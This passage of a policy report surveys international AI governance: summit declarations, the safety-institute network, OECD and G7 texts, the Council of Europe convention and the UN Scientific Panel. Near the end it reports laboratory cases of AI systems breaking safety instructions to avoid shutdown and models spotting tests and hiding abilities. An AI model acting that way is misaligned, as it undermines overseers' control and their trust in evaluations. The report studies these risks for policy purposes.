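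The United States gave no official explanation, as the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reports that it objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also mentions the language on diversity and inclusivity as a possible reason, but describes this as widespread speculation. The best direct evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he said he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Britain therefore wanted the text to do more about security and governance, while the United States, as far as anyone can establish, thought it did too much on other subjects.

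Some observers doubted the British account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which supports the official account because it fits the concern with national security. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less on either of the points Britain had raised. The United States endorsed it too. This does not prove that Britain took its lead from Washington in Paris, but the stated reasons alone do not explain why Britain refused the Paris text and endorsed the later one.

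Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all agreed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Paris list. Their absence attracted little attention. RUSI writes that several countries involved in the Bletchley process refused to sign, but it is not clear that all four deliberately refused.

### New Delhi, February 2026: seven themes and no frontier risk

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and it aimed to spread the benefits of AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, described this as democratising AI resources so that the technology "can reach everyone in society", as quoted in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The AI Impact Summit arranged its work under seven themes, which it called "chakras". The declaration, published in full by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), refers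 to at least one voluntary instrument for each theme.

| Theme | Voluntary instruments |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, which helps countries copy successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
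| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices that can be scaled up |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on training the workforce |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI and a playbook on AI infrastructure |

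The declaration requires very little of its members, even for a summit text. Governments only "take note" of most of these instruments, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without approving it. A state could endorse the declaration and use none of them. Their value will depend on what they eventually contain. A country with few AI specialists could benefit from a good library of safety tests or a tested way of using AI in clinics, but the declaration provides no budget for either.

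The words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The governments came closest to these subjects in the theme on secure and trusted AI, where they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The measures they recognised were technical solutions, voluntary steps led by industry and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The declaration omits governments' earlier concerns about AI-assisted weapons and systems that escape control.

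The New Delhi declaration attracted more members than any other in the series, and the count rose after the summit. On 21 February 2026 it had 88 members (86 countries and two international organisations), according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later it had 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. On 31 May 2026 the ministry's website listed 92 members (90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency). About 40 of the states were developing countries, a larger share than at Bletchley or Paris.

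The United States, China and the United Kingdom are all on that list, the first time since the Bletchley Declaration that all three have endorsed a main summit text. Russia, Iran and Israel are also on it. But the list does not include Nigeria, which had signed at both Bletchley and Paris, or South Africa, which had signed in Paris.

Differences between the New Delhi and Paris statements suggest why the United States came back. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN, gender equality or diversity, and it includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". It treats energy mostly as a matter of efficiency. These changes removed or softened nearly everything Washington had reportedly objected to. The United States had refused the Paris statement even though it required little more than the New Delhi one, which shows that light obligations are not enough to secure agreement.

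After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing multilateral commitments. But the series has continued, and Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). It will be held back to back with AI for Good, an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. Switzerland's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second returns safety to the agenda, but its wording is broad enough to cover almost any system. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle-physics laboratory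 CERN, will lead the preparations. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### The Network of AI safety institutes

While the summits moved to other subjects, government testers continued the technical work in a smaller group. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the EU had expressed an ambition to build an international network "among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. They said the partners might share things such as information about models' capabilities and risks, reports of safety incidents, and test data. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) described this as an agreement to launch a network of safety institutes.

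The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Statement of Intent but did not become separate members. Kenya, the only developing country among the founders, joined without having agreed to the Statement.

China was not a founding member of the Network. The Network grew out of a text that China had not joined, and that text calls for "appropriate research security practices", which suggests its members expected to handle sensitive information. China also had no obvious body to send at the time. CSIS reports that China announced its counterpart to an AI safety institute only around the time of the Paris summit, and that this body works somewhat differently from the American and British ones. Whatever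 the main reason, Chinese testers could not use the Network to compare methods with their American counterparts.

The members have run joint testing exercises, which have taught them more about how to test models than about which models are dangerous. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. If an agreement relies on thresholds, two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed one.

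A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. The prompts covered subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The strength of those safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. So did the reliability of using one AI model to grade another's answers, which the testers checked against human review. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore still be unsafe in another language, which is a practical reason to include more countries in the testing.

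The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Because agent testing was so new, the participants again focused on problems of method and did not try to rank the models. They did not jointly decide in any of the three exercises whether a company should release a frontier model, and the Network has no power to make such a decision.

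In December 2025 the members changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and the United States had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name describes the joint exercises fairly, so the change need not mean that the work became less useful. However, the word "safety" had also appeared less and less in the summit texts.

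### The summit texts side by side

The counts below refer to governments unless the table states otherwise.

| Text | Signatories | Main subject | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Risks of frontier AI | Central, with a warning of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; not China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Brief, on developers' responsibility and safety institutes |
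| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; not China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | The most detailed, with two dangerous abilities and a plan for thresholds |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at launch, one of them Chinese | Companies' management of severe risks | Central, with thresholds that each company sets for itself |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 states, the EU, the African Union and other bodies; China, but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Inclusion, sustainability and economic opportunity | A reference to the earlier summits and their voluntary commitments |
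| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency on 31 May 2026; includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom | Access to AI and its economic and social uses | None |

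## The OECD, G7 and Council of Europe agreements

Each summit host could change the guests and the subject, which is partly why the series moved from frontier AI at Bletchley to access and economic use in New Delhi. The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe had less freedom, because each already had members and a purpose when it took up AI. The OECD works on economic policy, so its principles aim to make AI both productive and trustworthy. The G7 wrote guidance for developers, and its members include the United States and the United Kingdom, home to all seven leading developers that the British government named at Bletchley. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its convention deals with AI's effects on them.

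### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019 as a Council recommendation, which is not legally binding but which the organisation expects its members to try to follow. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the principles as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

The principles have two parts. The first is for "AI actors", the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems. They should work towards inclusive growth and well-being, and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* adds that they should disclose enough about their systems for people to understand the results and challenge them. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, and AI actors should be accountable for how the systems work.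 The second part is for governments. AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* summarises its advice, which includes investing in research, keeping policy adaptable, preparing for changes in the labour market and cooperating internationally.

Safety is therefore one of several qualities a good AI system should have, and the principles apply to a program that screens job applications as much as to a frontier model. In May 2024 ministers revised them in response to general-purpose and generative AI. According to the OECD (2024), the new version deals more directly with privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity. It also calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. This is close to the concern about control in the Bletchley Declaration, but the principles contain no capability threshold and no separate rules for the most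 advanced models.

The OECD has influenced other agreements most clearly through its definition of an AI system. It describes one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the OECD, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use this definition in their laws or guidance. Governments can therefore mean the same thing by "AI system" even when they disagree about what to regulate. But the definition doesn't depend on how capable a system is, so it doesn't help governments decide which models count as frontier AI.

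The OECD had 38 members in 2024 (Kowalski and Mackenzie, 2024, *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*), but its AI principles had 47 adherents by May of that year. If every member adheres, the other nine are the EU and eight non-member countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. These countries accepted a text that OECD members had largely settled, although adherents as a group took part in the 2024 update.

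The principles gained political support outside the OECD through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, none of which are OECD members. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its text, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. Governments outside the OECD could support the principles this quickly because the principles are general and nobody checks whether a government follows them. For instance, a reference to democratic values leaves each government to decide what those values require.

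The OECD has also absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the EU founded in 2020 on the initiative of Canada and France. The OECD had housed the partnership's secretariat from the start, and the two bodies shared many members. In July 2024 they combined their AI work in a single partnership of 44 countries, which kept the Global Partnership's name. India had helped found the Global Partnership but does not belong to the OECD, so the merger gave it a place in the OECD's AI work that most developing countries still lacked.

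### The G7 code for advanced AI

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 G7 presidency, naming it after the city that hosted that year's summit. The process produced guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct, which G7 leaders published two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In December 2023 their digital ministers endorsed a wider package containing both. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first AI policy package that the group's democratic leaders had agreed on.

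The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems, including foundation models and generative AI. Like the Bletchley definition of frontier AI, this description gives no measurable test for whether a model counts. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists 11 actions in the code. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before release, watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They should also share information with one another and governments, adopt risk-management policies, and secure their systems against theft. The other five actions concern marking AI-generated content, safety research, using AI on global problems, technical standards, and safeguards for data.

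The code is more specific about frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration. Its first action asks developers to pay attention to whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber abilities, copy themselves or train other models. Ministers at the AI summits did not describe similar dangers until Seoul, about seven months later. This may be partly because the G7 governments were writing for companies that would have to test for these risks, whereas the Bletchley text had to be acceptable to 28 countries, including China.

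But the code asks developers only to take these actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which means taking more care where the danger is greater. It sets no capability threshold, and no government can penalise a company for ignoring it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa show that it also builds on policies G7 members already had. A developer that was already testing its models and publishing the results would have had to change little.

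### Reports from companies

The G7 has no permanent secretariat that could follow up on the code, so it turned to the OECD. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, a common questionnaire in which developers explain how they carry out the code's actions. The OECD publishes the answers so customers, researchers and governments can compare companies. By the launch, developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to submit reports, as had Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT.

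Nineteen organisations took part in the first round of reporting, and the OECD published their accounts of their own practices in 2025. These reports have some value because a company takes a risk if its public description of its tests later proves false. But readers cannot tell from them whether the tests were good enough, and a developer with something to hide can decline to report.

A second version of the framework followed in 2026, with a simpler form so that smaller enterprises could take part more easily. This should bring in more reports, but the code covers the most advanced systems, which only a few large developers can build. For frontier risk, one thorough report from each of these developers would be more useful than dozens from small firms.

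### The friends of the Hiroshima Process

To widen support for the G7's code, Japan created the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which lets other governments support the process without joining the G7. Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, announced it in May 2024 alongside an OECD ministerial meeting. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* describes it as a voluntary framework that began with more than 49 countries and regions. CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* puts the number at 49, most of them OECD members, so most of the governments the group first added were already close to the G7.

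By October 2025 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Partners’ Community, a parallel group for companies and other bodies, had 26 members. When the Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, the ministry counted 66 countries and regions and 38 organisations in its *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

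Members support "the spirit" of the process, a much weaker commitment than ratifying a treaty. At the Tokyo meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) agreed an action plan for the following year, which members carry out voluntarily. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists in its summary of the plan a workshop on the OECD principles and the reporting framework, organised with the OECD and Thailand's foreign ministry. Egypt, Singapore, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among those sharing information on governance and transparency. Another project, run by Singapore's media regulator with Japan and a preparatory school, compares the reporting framework with national rules so that a company might use one set of answers for several governments.

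These projects could help a government with little experience of AI policy. But the friends are supporting principles and a code that the G7 governments and the EU had already written. China, which has several developers of advanced models, is not in the G7 and did not help draft either text.

The G7 also shifted its attention towards the use of AI. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, its leaders issued *AI for Prosperity*, a statement that focused on adoption by governments and small businesses and on the energy AI requires. The Friends Group's 2026 meeting dealt with both governance and what Japan calls "social deployment", the practical use of AI in society. The 2023 code, with its advice on dangerous abilities, remains in place, but the later texts do much less to develop that advice.

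### Who negotiated the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe negotiated a treaty, which took longer. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and in 2022 a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began drafting one. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended the negotiations as observers. According to the Council of Europe, 11 non-member states helped draft the text: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. None was from Africa, and Japan was the only one from East or South Asia.

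States that helped draft the treaty did not have to sign it. The table shows the treaty's status on 26 November 2026, based on the Dutch government's Treaty Database and later notices from the Council of Europe's treaty office.

| Group | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The EU, as one signatory | Its 27 members individually |
| The 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye |
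| The 11 other negotiating states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed individually, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU's single signature. This makes the membership easy to misread, and the Council of Europe claims in a leaflet that the 21 signatories include "all G7 members".

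### Two ratifications out of five

The EU became the first party to ratify the convention on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the treaty office's November list showed no further ratifications by the 26th. The convention therefore had two of the five ratifications it needs and was not in force.

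The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification counts towards the three that must come from members. Two more members and one other signatory of any kind must still ratify. Unless EU countries begin to sign individually, the two members must come from the 18 others in the table's second row, 14 of which have already signed. Even if the three remaining ratifications had come in December 2026, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 April 2027.

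The treaty office records no ratification of the convention before May 2026, and France has not signed it. Some secondary accounts are wrong about this. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it.

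Once the convention is in force, countries that took no part in the negotiations will be able to join only if the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers invites them and every existing party agrees. A single party could therefore keep out any of these countries, including China.

### What the convention requires

The convention covers AI systems throughout their life wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It requires parties to protect equality and privacy, and to make someone accountable when AI causes harm (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Someone whose rights an AI system has significantly affected must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. If a public office used AI to refuse a person's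 benefits, these rules would help the person find out why and challenge the refusal.

Parties must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and again after major changes. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that it should ban or suspend them.

Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure" give governments considerable room in how they do all this. But each party must set up or choose an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. The text creates no new court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

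### The choice over private companies

The Council of Europe treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a party must address the risks but can choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking other measures. The party announces its choice when it signs or ratifies and can change it at any time. By late October 2026, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had announced a choice in the published record. The United States and the United Kingdom could wait until they ratified to announce theirs.

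This choice drew some of the strongest criticism of the convention. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an advocacy group on AI policy, was disappointed that the text "did not fully reach the AI systems that have the greatest impact", which she said were in the private sector. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the lack of clarity makes the law less predictable and endangers the treaty's aim. Two parties could treat the same company very differently and both comply with the convention.

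The critics are right about the uncertainty, but a government that chooses other measures must still address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Its reports must also cover those companies as well as public bodies. How much these requirements achieve will depend on how closely the parties examine one another's reports. The flexibility probably made it easier for governments with very different business laws to sign.

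### Security, defence and research

Parties need not apply the convention, including its rules on testing, transparency and complaints, to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any kind of organisation, so private contractors can benefit too. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, because the activities are still expected to respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law, although those duties already exist elsewhere.

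The convention does not cover national defence at all. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council of Europe's founding treaty, its Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The organisation's purpose therefore limited the scope of its AI agreement before negotiations began.

The exclusion of research matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could read that exception broadly and apply the convention to a dangerous experiment with a frontier model. It could instead decide that the convention does not cover a company's work before release, which is when developers first discover what a new model can do.

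### Binding duties and advanced AI

The convention is the only one of these three agreements that can bind states, but its drafters did not design it for risks from frontier AI. It contains no capability thresholds and does not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control. The G7 code addresses dangerous capabilities and the companies that might develop them, but those companies can ignore it without breaking any law.

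The gap is narrower than this contrast suggests, because a frontier model is an AI system under the convention's definition and a catastrophe would plainly violate the right to life. A party could therefore cite its duty to prevent and reduce risks as a reason to regulate frontier developers, and could even write the G7 code's actions into law. But another party could comply without doing either.

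The parties could also add rules on frontier AI later, because the convention allows further instruments on specific issues. Amending the convention would require every party's acceptance. Either course would work best if the United States, where most frontier developers are based, were a party. It signed the convention in September 2024 but had not ratified it by late November 2026. Until it does, the convention's duties can reach American developers mainly through other parties' markets. The EU's declaration already takes this approach by covering companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered.

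## The United Nations process

Most governments outside the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe could join those bodies' AI agreements only after others had written them, whereas every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly from the start. This affects scope as well as membership, because most UN members have no developers of frontier AI, and developing countries' joint statements in the Assembly have mainly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules.

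The UN process has produced two lasting bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference open to all member states. The table lists the Assembly's main decisions on civilian AI.

| Date | Decision | Result | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
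| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Consensus, no vote | Lead sponsor |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | Consensus, no vote | In favour |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Consensus, no vote | Joined the consensus |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus, no vote | Did not ask for a vote |
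| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft resolution on the two bodies, in committee only | 79 for, 57 against, 42 or 47 abstentions | Against |

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The text covers a wide range of subjects, including human rights, the environment, education and gender equality. It has no legal force, but some of its wording is blunt. Governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. China and other states with large surveillance programmes accepted this, which suggests they did not expect the text to constrain them much.

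The Recommendation's membership is usually given as 193 states, but these are not the same 193 states that belong to the UN. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and returned only in 2023, so it had no part in adopting the text. The Recommendation also came a year before the release of ChatGPT, when governments did not yet treat the most capable models as a separate subject.

### What the United States and China wanted in 2024

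The United States brought a resolution on AI to the General Assembly in March 2024, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. Resolution 78/265 promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. President Joe Biden had used the same three adjectives in the title of his executive order on AI the previous October, and the United States hoped other countries would start from its approach. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with international human-rights law. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but UN texts have continued to use the phrase.

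China followed in July with resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, or helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said his country had acted because the AI gap between developed and developing countries was growing. He also called the UN the most representative forum for AI governance. China had a commercial interest too. The resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, and Fu used the occasion to attack American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

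The United States supported the Chinese resolution anyway. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries backed it. The Assembly took no vote, so that figure must refer to the co-sponsors, and the remaining members accepted the text by not objecting. China and the United States could each easily support the other's resolution, because the Chinese one set no sum for rich countries to pay and the American one created no body to check how governments used AI.

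### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024, governments agreed to set up permanent bodies on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. Much of the compact concerns internet access, data and online safety. Its AI provisions included a commitment to create a scientific panel, according to the United Nations' website for the Panel, and a plan for a Global Dialogue. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had recommended both.

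In July 2024 Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and other internet pioneers complained in an open letter that states were drafting the compact among themselves and had given everyone else only weak ways to take part. The Dialogue partly addresses this complaint by letting companies, researchers and civil society groups attend and speak, but they have no vote on the resolutions that define its work.

Governments needed almost another year to settle what the two bodies would do. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, during which the wording on military AI became stricter. The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only recalled that the compact's own commitments concerned the non-military domain. In the next draft, negotiators added that the resolution itself did not cover the development or use of AI for military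 purposes. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states that all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are "limited to the non-military domain".

This limit is awkward for frontier AI because companies and armed forces can use the same model. The Panel may study whether a model can find weaknesses in computer systems but not how armed forces use that ability, although some of the gravest risks could come from such use. Without the limit, however, governments with large military AI programmes would have had a strong reason to oppose the resolution.

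The mandate also ties the Dialogue to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health, education and other subjects that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The purpose of the discussions is to help AI "contribute to the implementation of the Sustainable Development Goals" and to narrow digital divides. The UN General Assembly then lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
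- gaps in capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The resolution lists safety first but does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. A delegation can raise loss of control under the headings of safety or human oversight, but the other delegations do not have to discuss it.

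The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its main demands for robust capacity-building and meaningful participation. Denmark, speaking for the EU, valued the Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental participants. The United States could have demanded a recorded vote on the AI resolution and voted against it, but chose not to. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

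### Choosing the Scientific Panel

The Secretary-General invites applications, recommends a list of 40 people, and asks the Assembly to appoint them for three years. Candidates need outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the list must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. Members serve in a personal capacity, so governments can nominate experts but have no right to instruct them.

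The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, AP (2026) reports. The members elected two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, as the resolution requires. They are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

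The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Seventeen, including eight from Africa, come from developing countries, based on the World Bank's income groups at the time of their appointment. The cap on nationality most restricts the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which together have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers but only a tenth of the seats. Some members work outside the country they are listed under. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton.

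### The vote of February 2026 and the American objections

When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the Panel has the recorded support of about 60 per cent of the membership. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

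The American delegation called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and invoked national sovereignty. In its view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, added that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent" way the UN had chosen the members, AP reports. The United States would work with like-minded countries instead.

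The complaint about overreach is hard to reconcile with the Panel's powers. The Panel can summarise research but cannot make rules, inspect a company or even recommend a policy. The United States had itself used the Assembly to promote standards for AI two years earlier, so its objection reflects a change in US policy more than a settled view of the UN's competence. Unlike a single resolution, however, a standing body produces reports that inform yearly talks, and governments could later turn its conclusions into expectations that American companies would find hard to ignore. The United States may be objecting to that possibility rather than to the Panel's current powers.

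The complaint about selection has some merit, because the Assembly votes on the whole list and cannot reject individual names. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour but urged the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

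Even the Panel's supporters want different things from it. China asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue". The EU, joined by countries including Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, stressed scientific excellence and independence. A government could support the Panel without wanting more work on frontier risk.

### The Panel on frontier risk

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety, and it addresses frontier risk far more directly than any of the Assembly's resolutions. The Panel warns that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

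The experts describe both misuse and loss of control. Advanced systems may let novices do harm in fields such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and financial manipulation. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Under an agreement based on capability thresholds, a model that hides an ability during a test could therefore be rated below a threshold it has crossed.

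The Panel also found that developers still control such thresholds, without standard evaluations or outside verification. Government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share. The commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 had the same weakness, and it remained two years later.

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, and 91 per cent of the total came from the private sector. Safeguards also tend to be weaker in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

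These findings connect frontier safety and capacity-building, which governments often treat as competing priorities. A country with no testers of its own has to trust a foreign developer's account of what a model can do. The Panel suggests that national and regional AI safety institutes may help, as may seconding technical staff to regulators. Governments that came to the UN mainly for help with AI would therefore have a reason to support safety work too.

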